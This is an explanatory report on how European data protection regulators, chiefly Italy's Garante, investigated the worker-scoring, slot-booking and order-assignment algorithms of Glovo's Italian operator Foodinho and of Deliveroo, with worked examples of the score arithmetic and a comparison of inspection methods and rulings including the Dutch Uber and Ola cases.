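# How data protection regulators audited gig platforms' worker-scoring algorithms, and what their methods can show

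## Platform scores, the law and the kinds of access an auditor can have

Food-delivery and ride-hailing companies such as Glovo, Deliveroo and Uber manage their couriers and drivers largely through software that scores them, assigns them shifts and orders, and suspends or closes their accounts. Since 2019, European regulators, courts, researchers and workers have tried to find out how this software works, mostly without willing help from the companies. How can an outsider establish what a scoring system does when its operator describes only part of it?

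Italy has the fullest record of the problem. Its data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante), has twice investigated Foodinho, the company that runs Glovo in Italy. In an English summary of the first order, *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, the Garante wrote that the functioning of the company's algorithms "was disclosed only in part". According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the second investigation, Foodinho told couriers in its privacy notices that it did not profile them or make automated decisions, but inspectors found that it did both.

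### How a record becomes a score, and a score becomes work

Glovo's courier app and the company's servers and databases (the backend) record the orders a courier delivers, the hours they work, whether they check in for shifts they booked, and whether customers give a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Software calculates four measures from the records of the last 28 days on which the courier used the platform, then combines them into an excellence score from 0 to 5, using weights that differ by city.

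Foodinho divides delivery work into bookable periods called slots. It opens the calendar at 4 p.m. every Monday and Thursday, and couriers with higher scores can book before the others. Foodinho argued that couriers decide with full autonomy whether and when to work, but that holds only if slots are still free when couriers with low scores can book. The Garante checked the company's own table of slot occupancy and found many slots 100% full, including some every day in Rome and Milan. Foodinho also told couriers that it penalised no-shows because someone who books a slot and stays away harms others who could have had it, which is true only if slots are scarce.

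A low score also makes it harder for a courier to earn a better one, because the busiest slots bring the most orders, and both orders delivered and busy hours worked count towards the score.

A second program assigns the orders within a slot. In December 2022 Foodinho listed five inputs for it: the courier's vehicle, the courier's position, the distance to the pick-up point, the distance from there to the customer, and the phone's battery level. Seven months later the company's staff gave inspectors a longer list, which included how much cash the courier was carrying and any orders the courier already had from the same shop.

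The software can also remove couriers from a single slot if they leave the area, switch off location tracking or don't show up. It can block a courier's whole account until they take a required step, such as depositing cash collected from customers or replacing an expired document. It can also deactivate the account, usually permanently. Foodinho recorded 6,369 deactivations and 53,861 blocks in Italy in 2022, an average of about 1.5 blocks for each of the 36,545 couriers who delivered at least one order that year.

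Other platforms arrange the steps differently. When inspectors visited in June 2019, Deliveroo had about 8,000 riders in Italy, who booked the week's shifts in three waves each Monday, at 11 a.m., 3 p.m. and 5 p.m. According to the Garante's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l.* (2021), a rider's place in the queue depended on availability on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings and on turning up for booked shifts. The disputes at Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, have concerned how the platforms match drivers to rides, set prices and detect fraud.

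### The law an auditor can use

A worker's score is personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, applies to it. Most of the duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. For couriers in Italy, Foodinho is the controller, and GlovoApp23, the Spanish company that owns the platform, is its processor. These labels help to settle which country's authority may investigate. Foodinho argued that the Garante had no jurisdiction over a Spanish-owned platform, but this failed partly because Foodinho's own contracts and notices named it as controller. Uber, by contrast, has its main European establishment in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) (2023), acted as lead authority for drivers in several countries.

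Article 5 of the GDPR makes transparency a general principle, and Articles 12 and 13 spell out what it requires. A controller must tell people clearly and accessibly what it does with their data. If it makes automated decisions about them, it must also give them meaningful information about the logic and consequences of those decisions.

The second Foodinho investigation began with a breach of the accuracy requirement. Sebastian Galassi, a courier, died after a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while making a delivery for the company. An employee disabled his account, and the system then automatically sent it a message saying it had been deactivated for failure to comply with the terms and conditions, although he had not broken them. Foodinho called the message a human error. The Garante disagreed, because the company had configured the system to send the same text whenever an account's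 status changed.

The principle of data minimisation allows a controller to use only the data it needs for its purpose. Deliveroo's app recorded a rider's position every 12 seconds while the rider was online. The law firm A&O Shearman noted in *Italian data protection supervisory authority fines two food delivery companies* (2021) that the Garante considered the company's data collection disproportionate.

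Article 22 is the provision that applies most directly to scoring. It covers solely automated decisions, meaning decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a system makes without meaningful human involvement. One exception allows a company to make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, and the Garante accepted in both Foodinho cases that this exception applied. The company must then provide safeguards, including at least the rights to obtain human intervention, state one's view and contest the decision. The Garante faulted Foodinho for lacking adequate safeguards.

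The main question is usually whether a human was meaningfully involved. Foodinho denied taking any solely automated decisions. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a human check counts only if the person doing it has the authority and competence to change the outcome and considers all the relevant data. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a probability about someone can itself be a "decision" if another party relies on the result decisively, because a narrower reading would encourage companies to get round the rule. Under that ruling, a company gains little by describing its score as only an input to someone else's decision. An auditor then needs evidence of whether the humans in the process had any real influence.

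Two more provisions can produce such evidence. Article 15 entitles people to make an access request for the data a company holds on them and for information about automated decisions. Article 35 requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment before it starts any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. That assessment should give an auditor a description of the system and its dangers, but it was often missing. When inspectors arrived, Foodinho had assessed only its facial recognition, and Deliveroo Italy had not assessed its processing of riders' data because it did not think the processing met the criteria.

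Authorities also have powers that researchers and workers lack. The Garante can demand information and documents and inspect databases, and Italian law makes it an offence to give it false statements. It can order a company to change or stop its data processing, and it can impose fines. Fines for breaches of the basic principles may reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice*, an Italian commentary on the Foodinho litigation.

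### Five kinds of access

An external audit is an examination of a system by someone independent of its operator, whether or not they work on the operator's premises. The strongest evidence about Glovo's scoring came from inside Foodinho's registered office in Milan, where inspectors watched staff use the company's systems and took away data. Foodinho also submitted an expert report that drew on its internal databases, but the report was not independent because the company supplied both the expert and the data.

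The five kinds of access, from shallowest to deepest, are public documents, the worker's app, workers' own records, supervised use of the company's systems, and database exports with the queries that produced them.

Anyone can read a platform's privacy notices, terms and conditions, and help pages. These public documents are most useful as sources of claims to check against other evidence. Foodinho told the Garante that handing an order back for reassignment had no effect on a courier's score, but it warned couriers on its help page that frequent reassignments could make them lose time and slow the growth of that score. An outsider could have found the warning but could not have determined which statement was right.

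An analyst can learn more by studying the code of the worker's app and recording its network traffic to see which data leave the phone and which values come back. Working out what software does without the maker's documents is called reverse engineering. The analyst still has only black-box access to the score, meaning a view of some inputs and outputs, because the backend calculates it.

In July 2023, inspectors examining the data that passed between Foodinho's courier app and its backend saw the excellence score and a second value called "rating". Foodinho's representatives did not know what the second value was. The inspectors then found a database table of ratings between 0 and 1 that the system had calculated from customer feedback. The company explained that these ratings belonged to a business model it did not use in Italy, and that the figure in the app was left over from an older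 version. It said the backend had given every courier a 4.5 since 2021, and a live call to the backend returned 4.5. Someone who had seen only one courier's app traffic could easily have mistaken that number for a very good customer rating.

Workers obtain their own records through access requests, and the Dutch cases grew out of such requests. Drivers wanted to know how Uber's matching and pricing systems worked and how it calculated average ratings, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of one of the appeal rulings. For Ola, WageIndicator lists a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys. Such records can reveal data and categories that no public document mentions. But the company prepares them, and each worker receives only their own history, so any comparison requires many workers to pool their records. Making a request can also be difficult.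 Part of the decision by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concerned how easily Uber's drivers could reach the online form for access requests.

During supervised use of a company's systems, an employee logs in and the inspectors direct the search and note what appears, so they see what the staff see. At Deliveroo, inspectors opened an internal tool called Atlas and found that by default it displayed riders from every country where the group operated. Company policy forbade staff to look at foreign riders' data, but the software allowed it, which the inspectors could not have learned from policy documents. This method is limited because screens tend to show one rider or one order at a time, and only the fields that the tool's designers chose to include.

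A database export can cover every courier in the country, so an auditor can use it to count cases. The auditor also needs the query that selected the rows, because the selection can decide the result in advance. Foodinho's expert report on deactivations relied on a query that kept only records containing a human operator's e-mail address, so it could not have found a deactivation made by the system alone. The Garante could point this out because it had the text of the query as well as the figures.

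The deeper kinds of access, though, depend on the company's staff to log in, run the search and explain the field names, and their explanations can be wrong, as the rating episode showed. The shallower kinds can help catch such errors, because a courier's records or a help page may contradict what an employee tells an inspector.

The Italian cases in the table rest on inspections and the Dutch ones mainly on drivers' requests for information. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) described the first Dutch judgments. The table draws on IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings* and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) for the appeals. The latest entry comes from the claim in the collective action *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*.

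| Date | Case | Main evidence or basis | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Uber (two cases) and Ola, Amsterdam District Court | Drivers' legal claims | Court orders Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, a first in the Netherlands | Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius |
| 10 June 2021 | Foodinho (Glovo), Italy | Inspection, July 2019 | €2.6 million fine and orders; a Milan court annulled the decision in 2022, the Court of Cassation reversed that in 2023, and the decision is now final | Garante, Garante |
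| 22 July 2021 | Deliveroo Italy | Inspection, June 2019 | €2.5 million fine and orders | Garante, A&O Shearman |
| 4 April 2023 | Uber (two rulings) and Ola, Amsterdam Court of Appeal | Drivers' requests for their data | Court recognises a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions | IViR |
| October 2023 | Uber, follow-up ruling | Failure to comply with the April ruling | €584,000 in penalty payments | Eurofound |
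| 13 November 2024 | Foodinho (Glovo), Italy | Inspections, December 2022 to July 2023 | €5 million fine and orders | Garante |
| 2026 | Uber, Dutch collective action | Claim under Article 22 | Claimants allege that automated pay-setting and ride allocation are unlawful | *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* |

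## How the riders' scores were calculated

Foodinho's staff gave the most detailed account of Glovo's excellence score when inspectors visited on 28 February and 1 March 2023. The Garante published it in its 2024 decision, along with the weights used in Florence, where Sebastian Galassi had worked. Although the account is in words rather than code, an outsider can use it to reconstruct most of the arithmetic.

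### Four measures on one scale

The score's four parameters had the following weights in Florence.

| Parameter | What it measured | Weight in Florence |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Orders delivered | 45% |
| No-show | Booked slots for which the courier did not check in | 5% |
| Customer rating | Customer feedback attributable to the courier | 33% |
| High-demand slots | Time worked in the busiest slots, relative to all such time | 17% |

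Each parameter was based on 28 days of use, which did not have to be consecutive. If a day of use means a day worked, the record of a courier who works two days a week goes back 14 weeks, so a bad evening stays in that courier's score much longer than it would for someone who works every day.

Couriers could check in from 25 minutes before a slot began until 10 minutes after. They could cancel without penalty up to one minute before the start, even if they had checked in. The no-show parameter therefore penalised couriers who neither turned up nor cancelled.

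Foodinho counted six hours a week as high demand, usually three at dinner time on Saturday and three on Sunday. A courier who never worked those hours got 0 on that parameter, no matter how many deliveries they made at other times.

The system rescaled each parameter from 0 to 5 against the city's whole fleet. Foodinho gave an example: if the lowest value among the couriers is 4 and the highest is 5, the system stretches the range from 4–5 to 0–5. The standard formula for this is

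5(x − min)/(max − min)

where x is the courier's own value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values in the city. Strictly, the company's example fixes only the two ends of the scale. The formula adds the assumption that the system stretches everything in between evenly, which is what people normally mean by this kind of rescaling. A courier with 4.2 in the company's example would then get 1, although 4.2 out of 5 sounds like a good result.

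The scale must run the other way for no-shows, since the formula would otherwise give a 5 to the rider who missed the most slots. Foodinho's staff did not explain this conversion, so the example below starts from already rescaled values.

Take a courier in Florence with 3 for orders delivered, 5 for no-shows (the best in the city), 4 for customer ratings and 1 for high-demand slots. The weighted total is

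0.45 × 3 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.33 × 4 + 0.17 × 1 = 1.35 + 0.25 + 1.32 + 0.17 = 3.09

The system then also rescales this total, 3.09, against the rest of the fleet. The courier's final score would be 2.95 if totals in Florence ran from 1.2 to 4.4, but 4 if they ran from 1.09 to 3.59.

The weights also show that the number of orders delivered affected scores most in Florence. Before the final rescaling, the gap between the worst and best courier there was 2.25 points for orders delivered, 1.65 for customer ratings, 0.85 for high-demand slots and 0.25 for no-shows. Foodinho defended the no-show parameter as a protection for other couriers, but it had little influence on the score in Florence.

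This helps to explain Foodinho's conflicting statements about whether handing back orders affected the score. Handing back orders was not one of the four parameters, so the company's denial was technically correct. But a courier who hands back an order has to wait for another, so they deliver fewer orders and score lower on the parameter with the largest weight. The Garante concluded that the parameters reduced the work available to couriers who turned orders down, which Italian law forbids.

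### When only the other couriers change

The system scored couriers relative to the rest of the fleet, so a courier's score could fall even if their own work didn't change. Suppose the courier in the example delivered 120 orders in a city where totals ranged from 0 to 200. Ignoring the extra weight for recent days, the formula gives 5 × 120/200 = 3. If the busiest courier then reaches 240 orders, the same 120 orders are worth 2.5, and the weighted total drops from 3.09 to about 2.87.

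A rise in the fleet's lowest total can also reduce a courier's score. If the least active couriers leave and the lowest total rises from 0 to 40, with the highest still at 200, the courier's 120 orders again give 5 × 80/160 = 2.5. In either case, the courier could not find the cause in their own records, because it is a change in the fleet's minimum or maximum.

This would matter less if every score fell without changing the ranking, because booking depends on rank. But rescaling one parameter can also change the ranking. Suppose courier A has delivered 150 orders and courier B 100, again on a range of 0 to 200. Their values for orders are 3.75 and 2.5, which puts A ahead by 0.56 points after weighting. B's customer rating is 1.5 points higher, which reduces A's lead by 0.50 points after weighting, and they are level on everything else. A's total is slightly higher, so A ranks above B.

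If a third courier then delivers 300 orders, A's value falls to 2.5 and B's to 1.67. A's lead on orders shrinks to 0.38 points and B moves ahead, although neither has done anything differently. The third courier's high count brings the other couriers' order values closer together, so orders now separate A from B less than the 45% weight suggests. The final rescaling of the totals cannot cause such a reversal, because it stretches every total in the same way.

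In February 2024 Foodinho told the Garante that it intended to remove the rescaling, as part of a plan to use less data in the calculation.

### What stayed undisclosed

Foodinho's staff said that recent performance counted for more than performance 28 days earlier, but the published account gives no figures. The latest seven days would carry 25% of the weight if all 28 days counted equally, 43% if the weight rose in equal steps from the oldest day to the newest, and 53% if it halved with each week of age. Both unequal schemes fit the company's description, but a courier who had just had a bad week would score noticeably lower under the one that halves the weight weekly.

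It is also unclear where this weighting entered the calculation. The staff said that it applied to the overall score, but parameter names such as "Sum Seniority Normalised" suggest that the system added up daily values before rescaling them. Weighting before rescaling can produce different scores from weighting afterwards. The staff also did not explain how a customer's thumbs up or thumbs down became a number. The company's description does not give the missing weights, though someone with enough couriers' data might be able to estimate them.

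Couriers had less information than the inspectors. They could see the thumbs up and thumbs down they had received, but could not link them to particular customers or orders. From August 2022, Italian law required companies to explain the logic and main parameters of fully automated systems that manage workers. Foodinho adopted its first notice under that law on 18 May 2023, and the Garante found that the notice lacked information on both the logic and the main parameters.

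### From score to slot

A courier's score affected their income mainly through the booking calendar. The Garante's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021) records how Foodinho explained this calendar to inspectors in July 2019. The company used past orders and the rate of no-shows and refused orders to forecast how many couriers it needed in each one-hour slot. It then opened that number of places, and couriers with higher scores saw the calendar earlier.

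Foodinho said that it held back some places in every slot to avoid penalising new couriers too heavily. Couriers therefore booked first in an order set by their scores, and later anyone could book the remaining places. The company did not say how many places it held back, and the Garante concluded that this did not substantially change how the system worked. In the 2024 decision, the Garante described the Monday and Thursday bookings simply as priority by score.

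Because popular slots filled up, a courier's place in the queue mattered more than their score. A courier with a score of 3 could book a Saturday evening in a city with many slots but miss out in a city with few.

Couriers could also book slots that others had cancelled. Speed seems to have mattered, because Foodinho told the Garante that its grounds for deactivating couriers included using bots to book a slot as soon as another courier gave it up, sometimes in under a second.

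### The formula inspectors found in 2019

The excellence score worked differently at the time of the first inspection, when it had five components. Foodinho repeated their weights in its written defence of March 2021.

| Component | July 2019 | Florence, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 10% | 45% |
| Customer feedback | 15% | 33% |
| Feedback from restaurants and shops | 5% | None |
| High-demand slots | 35% | 17% |
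| Productivity | 35% | None |
| No-shows | Check-ins counted under productivity | 5% |

Productivity depended on how many orders the system offered, whether the courier accepted them within 30 seconds, and whether the courier checked in on time. Refusing an order therefore lowered the score directly, whereas by 2023 it did so only by reducing the number of orders the courier delivered. Couriers could raise their score by letting the app accept orders automatically.

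New couriers started with a default score. Foodinho told inspectors that the system began calculating a courier's score after 50 delivered orders and used only the latest 50. The scores the inspectors saw were on a scale from 0 to 100.

Some of the formulas are known because Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, obtained an internal document from GlovoApp23 and passed it to its Italian counterpart, the Garante. The Garante quoted parts of it in the original Spanish. A courier's score for high-demand slots was the smaller of 1 and n/60, where n is the number of orders delivered in those slots in the last 28 days. A courier with 30 such orders scored 0.5, and one with 60 or more scored 1. The system left these slots out of the calculation if the courier had chosen fewer than five of them over seven consecutive days.

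This does not fit what Foodinho told the inspectors. If the score used only the last 50 orders, nobody could have reached 60. Either the high-demand component had its own time window, or the two descriptions are of different versions of the system.

For feedback from restaurants and shops, the document describes the score as the larger of 0 and a value that falls by a constant of 0.2 as negative ratings accumulate over 50 orders. The wording is loose, but the most natural reading is 1 − 0.2n, where n is the number of negative ratings, so five would reduce this component to 0. Positive ratings added nothing, so a rider could recover only by delivering more orders until the negative ratings dropped out of the last 50. The Garante objected that this gave negative feedback too much weight.

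Customers who gave a thumbs down could choose among several reasons, but only unprofessional behaviour and carrying the goods incorrectly affected the courier's score. Complaints about late or missing deliveries had no effect on it. For complaints from restaurants and shops, only unprofessional behaviour and turning up without the delivery backpack counted.

With a fixed target such as 60 orders, one rider's busy month could not lower another's result. The component for orders delivered may have depended more on other riders, because Foodinho set the number of orders that earned full marks at what it called the 15th percentile. Staff could change this threshold for each city. One exceptional rider would still have affected other riders' scores much less than under the later formula, where the highest value in the city set the top of the scale.

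### Which courier gets the order

The Garante's 2021 decision calls the order-assignment program Jarvis. Foodinho said its parent company had developed the program and ran it. The Italian company could not alter the algorithm but could enter local settings. Jarvis generally gave an order to the courier nearest the pick-up point, adjusting for the type of delivery and those settings.

Foodinho described the inputs three times in four years, and each list was different.

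| Input | August 2019 | December 2022 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier's position | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Pick-up and delivery points, or the distances to them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vehicle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Special requirements of the order | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Phone battery | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum distance for the vehicle | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
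| Orders already assigned from the same shop | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Cash the courier is carrying | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

The July 2023 additions could affect which orders a courier received in ways that nobody could have predicted from the December 2022 list. Staff said that the amount of cash a courier held affected the type of order they received, so someone who had not yet deposited the day's takings might be passed over for cash orders. A courier who already had an order from a shop might also get a second one from there, even if a colleague was closer.

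The program may have changed in those seven months, or the first answer may have been incomplete. The Garante did not determine which. It recorded the longer list in its account of the inspection, but relied on the December list of five inputs when it concluded that the program made solely automated decisions. Those five inputs were enough to support that legal conclusion, but not to predict which rider will get an order.

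Even the July list was incomplete. Staff presented it as examples, and it left out the courier's position, which a program that matches couriers to nearby shops almost certainly needs. In September 2023 Foodinho mentioned another rule. If only a bicycle could reach the customer, for instance because the area banned motorcycles, two outside services, mParticle and Braze, limited the notification to couriers with bicycles.

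None of the three lists includes the excellence score, but the lists have gaps, so this is only weak evidence that the score had no influence on who received an order. The Garante had asked during the first investigation how Jarvis interacted with the score and did not get a full explanation. Foodinho also gave no weights or order of priority for Jarvis's inputs, so outsiders cannot do the kind of calculation for Jarvis that they can do for the score.

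### Deliveroo's ranking and order assignment

Deliveroo ranked its riders only on their availability on weekend evenings and their attendance at booked shifts. The Garante's 2021 decision on the company also records how riders' actions affected their percentage score.

Riders kept their percentage if they cancelled before a shift began, but lost some of it if they failed to log in after the shift had started. Refusing an order while online did not affect the percentage, although it could reduce the rider's pay. The system recorded both refusals and cancellations. Customers' ratings were attached to the order, not the rider. At Glovo in 2019, by contrast, both refusals and negative customer feedback lowered a courier's score.

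The company's account shows which way each action moved the percentage, but not by how much. It omits the weights of the two criteria and the percentage a rider needed for the 11 a.m. booking time. Deliveroo Italy said it did not decide the logic of the processing, and the group's data protection officer said the British parent company did.

The ranking was no longer in use by 31 December 2020, when a court in Bologna ruled on whether it discriminated against riders. In a commentary on the ruling, Fava calls the ranking Frank, the algorithm Deliveroo had previously used to schedule riders' sessions.

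Deliveroo's system assigned orders based on the positions of the rider, the restaurant and the customer, and on the rider's vehicle. If the rider did not take the order within 60 seconds, the system automatically passed it to someone else. According to a summary on JD Supra, the Garante found that Deliveroo was not transparent enough about its algorithms for shift booking and order assignment.

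## How inspectors gathered evidence at company offices

Most of what outsiders know about Glovo's scoring comes from the eight days inspectors spent at Foodinho's registered office, two in July 2019 and six between December 2022 and July 2023. The second investigation began with a single message to the account of a courier who had just died.

### From a news report to a decision

Sebastian Galassi crashed on 1 October 2022. At 5:57 p.m. the next day, Foodinho's head of external relations received a news agency's report that an unnamed rider had died in Florence while delivering for Glovo. At 9:01 a.m. on 3 October, a manager in the operations team told an employee to "do as for the others", which meant setting the account to "disabled" and leaving a note in the description field.

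The system then sent Galassi's account the message about breaking the terms and conditions. Glovo added in the message that it sometimes had to take measures when a user did not behave correctly. Galassi's family made the text public, and the newspaper *La Repubblica* published a screenshot on 4 October.

The Garante opened a case because of the press reports. It delegated the visits to a unit of the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police, that specialises in privacy and technological fraud. The officers first came on 13 and 14 December 2022 and looked mainly at how staff had closed Galassi's account and what staff could see about other couriers. They returned on 28 February and 1 March 2023 to ask about the score and about blocked and deactivated accounts. In July 2023 someone reported concerns about the courier app to the Garante, and a third visit followed on 26 and 27 July, this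 time with technical checks on the app and its backend.

The Garante sent Foodinho formal charges on 11 October 2023. The company answered in writing two months later, had a hearing on 21 December, and sent further submissions in January, February and June 2024, mostly about changes it had made or planned. It complained that the case was a "photocopy" of the 2019 one. The Garante disagreed because the new inspections covered a later period and practices the regulator had not assessed before, including account closures and facial recognition. It issued its decision on 13 November 2024.

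### What the inspectors asked for

The inspectors combined supervised use of the live system with material in many other forms.

| Form of evidence | Example from the second investigation | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Staff operating the live system | Galassi's account page and a live map of couriers | December 2022 |
| Contracts | Standard courier contracts and Foodinho's franchise agreement with GlovoApp23 | December 2022 |
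| Tables | Percentage of places filled in each slot | December 2022 |
| Screenshots | What the Head of Operations could see of couriers abroad | February 2023 |
| Account counts | Blocks and deactivations in 2022 | February 2023 |
| Database exports | Deactivation records, with the query that selected them | February 2023 |
| Internal chat | Extract from the operations team's Slack messages | February 2023 |
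| Training slides | Rules on couriers who hand back orders | March 2023 |
| Impact assessment | Facial recognition, dated October 2020 | March 2023 |
| Written answers | Replies to questions that staff could not answer during a visit | After each visit |

The data inspectors could see depended on whose login they used. In December 2022 the Head of Operations logged in and opened the live map, which could show any city in the world where Glovo operated. Clicking on a courier's icon showed the courier's phone number and vehicle, and another click showed their documents and delivery history.

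Inspectors could not always get the evidence they needed through the most senior employee's login. In 2019, Foodinho's general manager could not open the riders' scores, which the company kept in a Google Docs spreadsheet outside its main management system. Inspectors opened the spreadsheet with the Head of Operations' credentials. The general manager also could not play back a recorded phone call, and Foodinho later cited this as proof that it restricted access properly. The Garante replied that the failed attempt did not prove this. More than 600 people had live-operations profiles with full access to riders' data.

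When staff could not answer a question, the inspectors recorded it as open and the company replied in writing. The replies came 13 days after the first visit, 15 days after the second and seven weeks after the third. They included some of the most useful evidence, such as the slot table and the training slides. But the delay gave the company time to decide how to word its answers and which documents to send.

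The Garante asked how many people across the whole Glovo group could look at couriers in other countries, and never got an answer. Foodinho gave figures for its own staff and its call centres, which add up to 321 people with access to the live map, but argued that the group-wide number was outside the Garante's powers.

The wording of a request could matter later. In 2019 the inspectors asked for a standard copy of the privacy notice for riders. When the Garante objected that Foodinho had not explained how riders received it, the company replied that the inspectors had not asked about this. It also claimed that riders learned about location tracking and ratings in interviews and training sessions. As evidence, it supplied an undated weekly timetable with entries such as "Welcome Glovo" and "Chats customers". The Garante found nothing in it about what riders were told. An inspector who collects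 a notice should ask at the same time for proof that workers received it.

Giving the Garante false statements or documents is punishable by six months to three years in prison under Article 168 of Italy's privacy code, and the Garante reminded Foodinho of this in both decisions. The threat gives staff a reason not to lie, but they may not know the answers to inspectors' questions. For example, the employee who disabled Galassi's account told inspectors that they did not know how the automatic e-mail worked, because the Spanish parent company was responsible for it.

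That employee also remembered getting the instruction orally. In February the company handed over a Slack extract in which the manager gave the instruction in writing. Both accounts may be true, but the phrase "as for the others" appears only in the chat. The Garante concluded from it that Foodinho had already used the same procedure in similar cases. The inspectors saw only the part of the conversation that the company gave them.

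### Comparing statements with records

The Garante made most of its findings by comparing what the company had told the regulator or couriers with records the company used in its daily work, such as account pages, spreadsheets and chats. These records are good evidence because staff produce them to run the business and have little reason to shape them for a regulator.

Internal documents can still be hard to interpret. In December 2022 Foodinho told the Garante that handing back an order did not affect a courier's chances of getting other orders. But according to its own training slides for staff, if a courier handed back even one order in a slot, the collective agreement allowed the company to remove the courier's "Guaranteed" status from adjacent slots. For the time being, according to the slides, the company did this only when the courier had handed back every order in a slot, though cities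 could set their own rule.

Foodinho agreed that it could remove a courier's "Guaranteed" status but denied that this reduced anyone's work. The Garante took "Guaranteed" to mean the booking itself, so a courier who lost the status also lost the orders in that slot. But neither the lines it quoted nor Foodinho's defence makes clear what the word means, and it could also refer to guaranteed pay. In that case the courier would lose money but keep the slot, and Foodinho's denial could be true. Inspectors could have settled the matter by asking an employee to show what happened to one courier's calendar after a removal.

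### The "human error" message

Foodinho blamed human error for the message to Galassi, but its explanation changed. In December 2022 it wrote that an employee had disabled the account by hand and that the system had then sent the message automatically and by mistake, because there was no standard text for such a case. On 1 March 2023, staff explained that the system sent this message whenever an account's status changed, in addition to any more specific message. In its defence, the company said the error was the employee's change of status, which did not match any case the system provided for.

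The inspectors had already seen why it did not match. To disable an account, an employee had to pick a reason from a fixed list that did not include death. The employee who disabled Galassi's account picked "other", and his account page showed "DISABLED (Reason-other)". A more careful employee would have had the same list and, if the staff's description in March was right, would have triggered the same message. The only way to avoid the message was to leave the account open, which the company did not want because someone else might have used the account.

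The Garante blamed the system's configuration, which extended its finding from the one message in the complaint to every courier. The message implied that the closure was final and did not mention any way to reverse it. But couriers facing deactivation normally had six days to respond while their accounts were only suspended, and blocks were meant to be temporary. If the system sent the message at every change of status, it sent it at least 60,000 times in Italy in 2022, mostly to people who could still get their accounts back.

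Foodinho argued that it had signed contracts with 120,857 couriers since 2016 and could not avoid standardised messages. The Garante accepted standardised messages, but expected them to vary by situation and explain how to get an account back. The company also argued that the GDPR does not protect the dead. The Garante answered that Italian law extends some data protection rights to people who have died, and that its investigation concerned all of Foodinho's riders anyway.

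This evidence is weak because the Garante relied on the company's own description of what triggered the message. Inspectors could have checked this description directly by changing a test account's status once for each listed reason and seeing which messages went out.

### "Free" booking and full slots

The Garante needed two documents to refute Foodinho's claim that couriers booked slots freely. In December 2022, the company sent an occupancy table showing the percentage of places filled in each slot. At the February visit, the Garante requested and received information on individual cities, which allowed it to identify the slots that were full each day in Rome and Milan.

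Couriers booked in order of score, so those who missed out on a full slot probably had lower scores. But the percentage of places filled does not show how many couriers wanted one. A slot with 50 places is 100% full whether 50 couriers want it or 200 do, and couriers miss out only in the second case. The Garante wrote that more couriers were available for the full slots than the company needed. The table does not quite prove this, but Foodinho's justification for the no-show penalty makes it very likely. So do the company's statements about booking bots, because few people would bother with a bot if there were places to spare.

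Neither the table nor these statements show how large the effect was. To measure it, an auditor would need the time of each booking and the courier's score at that moment. These records would show how quickly slots filled and the score below which couriers found none left. The booking system presumably recorded the times, since Foodinho said it detected bots by looking for bookings made too fast for a human.

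### Notices that denied profiling

Foodinho denied profiling and making automated decisions. To test this, the Garante compared the excellence score with the GDPR, which defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability, behaviour or location.

The Garante went through the parameters one at a time. Orders delivered and work in high-demand slots measured performance, no-shows measured reliability, and customer ratings measured behaviour. Order assignment also used the courier's location. The inspectors did not need source code for this because the company's staff had described the parameters.

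In its 2021 decision, the Garante had already found the same denials false in an earlier Foodinho notice, which also claimed that the company had generated all the parameters manually. Foodinho still included the denials in the notices it attached to couriers' contracts in March 2023.

Foodinho's documents could also overstate what it did. In its December 2022 notice, the company told couriers that it had used facial recognition since November 2020, although it had suspended the check in July 2022. In its terms and conditions, it reserved the right to close an account "for any reason or no reason", but it told inspectors that it did so only on specific grounds. Someone who had read only these documents would have thought that the facial recognition check was still running, and would not have known about a profile that Foodinho was using.

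Inspectors also tested whether couriers could read the notice. On 26 July 2023, the link under the login form on the couriers' website did not work, and the link at the bottom of the page led to a 2019 version that was not available in Italian. Foodinho blamed a mistake in moving the site's content to new software.

### How the 2019 inspections differed

The Garante inspected Deliveroo in June 2019 and Foodinho on 16 and 17 July. The inspectors checked each company's general compliance, including how long it kept data and which staff could access it. Neither visit followed a death or a scandal. Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021) describes the resulting Foodinho order as the authority's first decision on riders, after a first round of inspections.

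On both visits, inspectors found that company staff could display riders from other countries, at Deliveroo through the Atlas tool. Enforcement Tracker's *Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* lists nearly the same GDPR articles for the Deliveroo fine as the Garante applied to Foodinho.

The Garante obtained more detail about Foodinho's score than about Deliveroo's ranking. A lawyer at Glovo's parent company took part in the Foodinho inspection by phone from Barcelona, and four weeks later Foodinho sent 15 attachments, including separate descriptions of the algorithms for scoring riders and assigning orders. In September 2020, the Garante received the papers that Spain's AEPD had obtained from the parent company, and it used three of them in its charges. These papers were useful partly because Foodinho had not selected them for the Italian case.

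In 2019 the inspectors visited Foodinho once and followed up in writing. In the second investigation, they could use each visit to check answers from the previous one. For example, the company's expert report arrived after the December visit, and in February the inspectors collected the data and queries behind it. In March 2023 Foodinho claimed that staff in Italy did not use "bad rating" as a reason for closing accounts. The Garante could compare this claim with records it had collected two weeks earlier.

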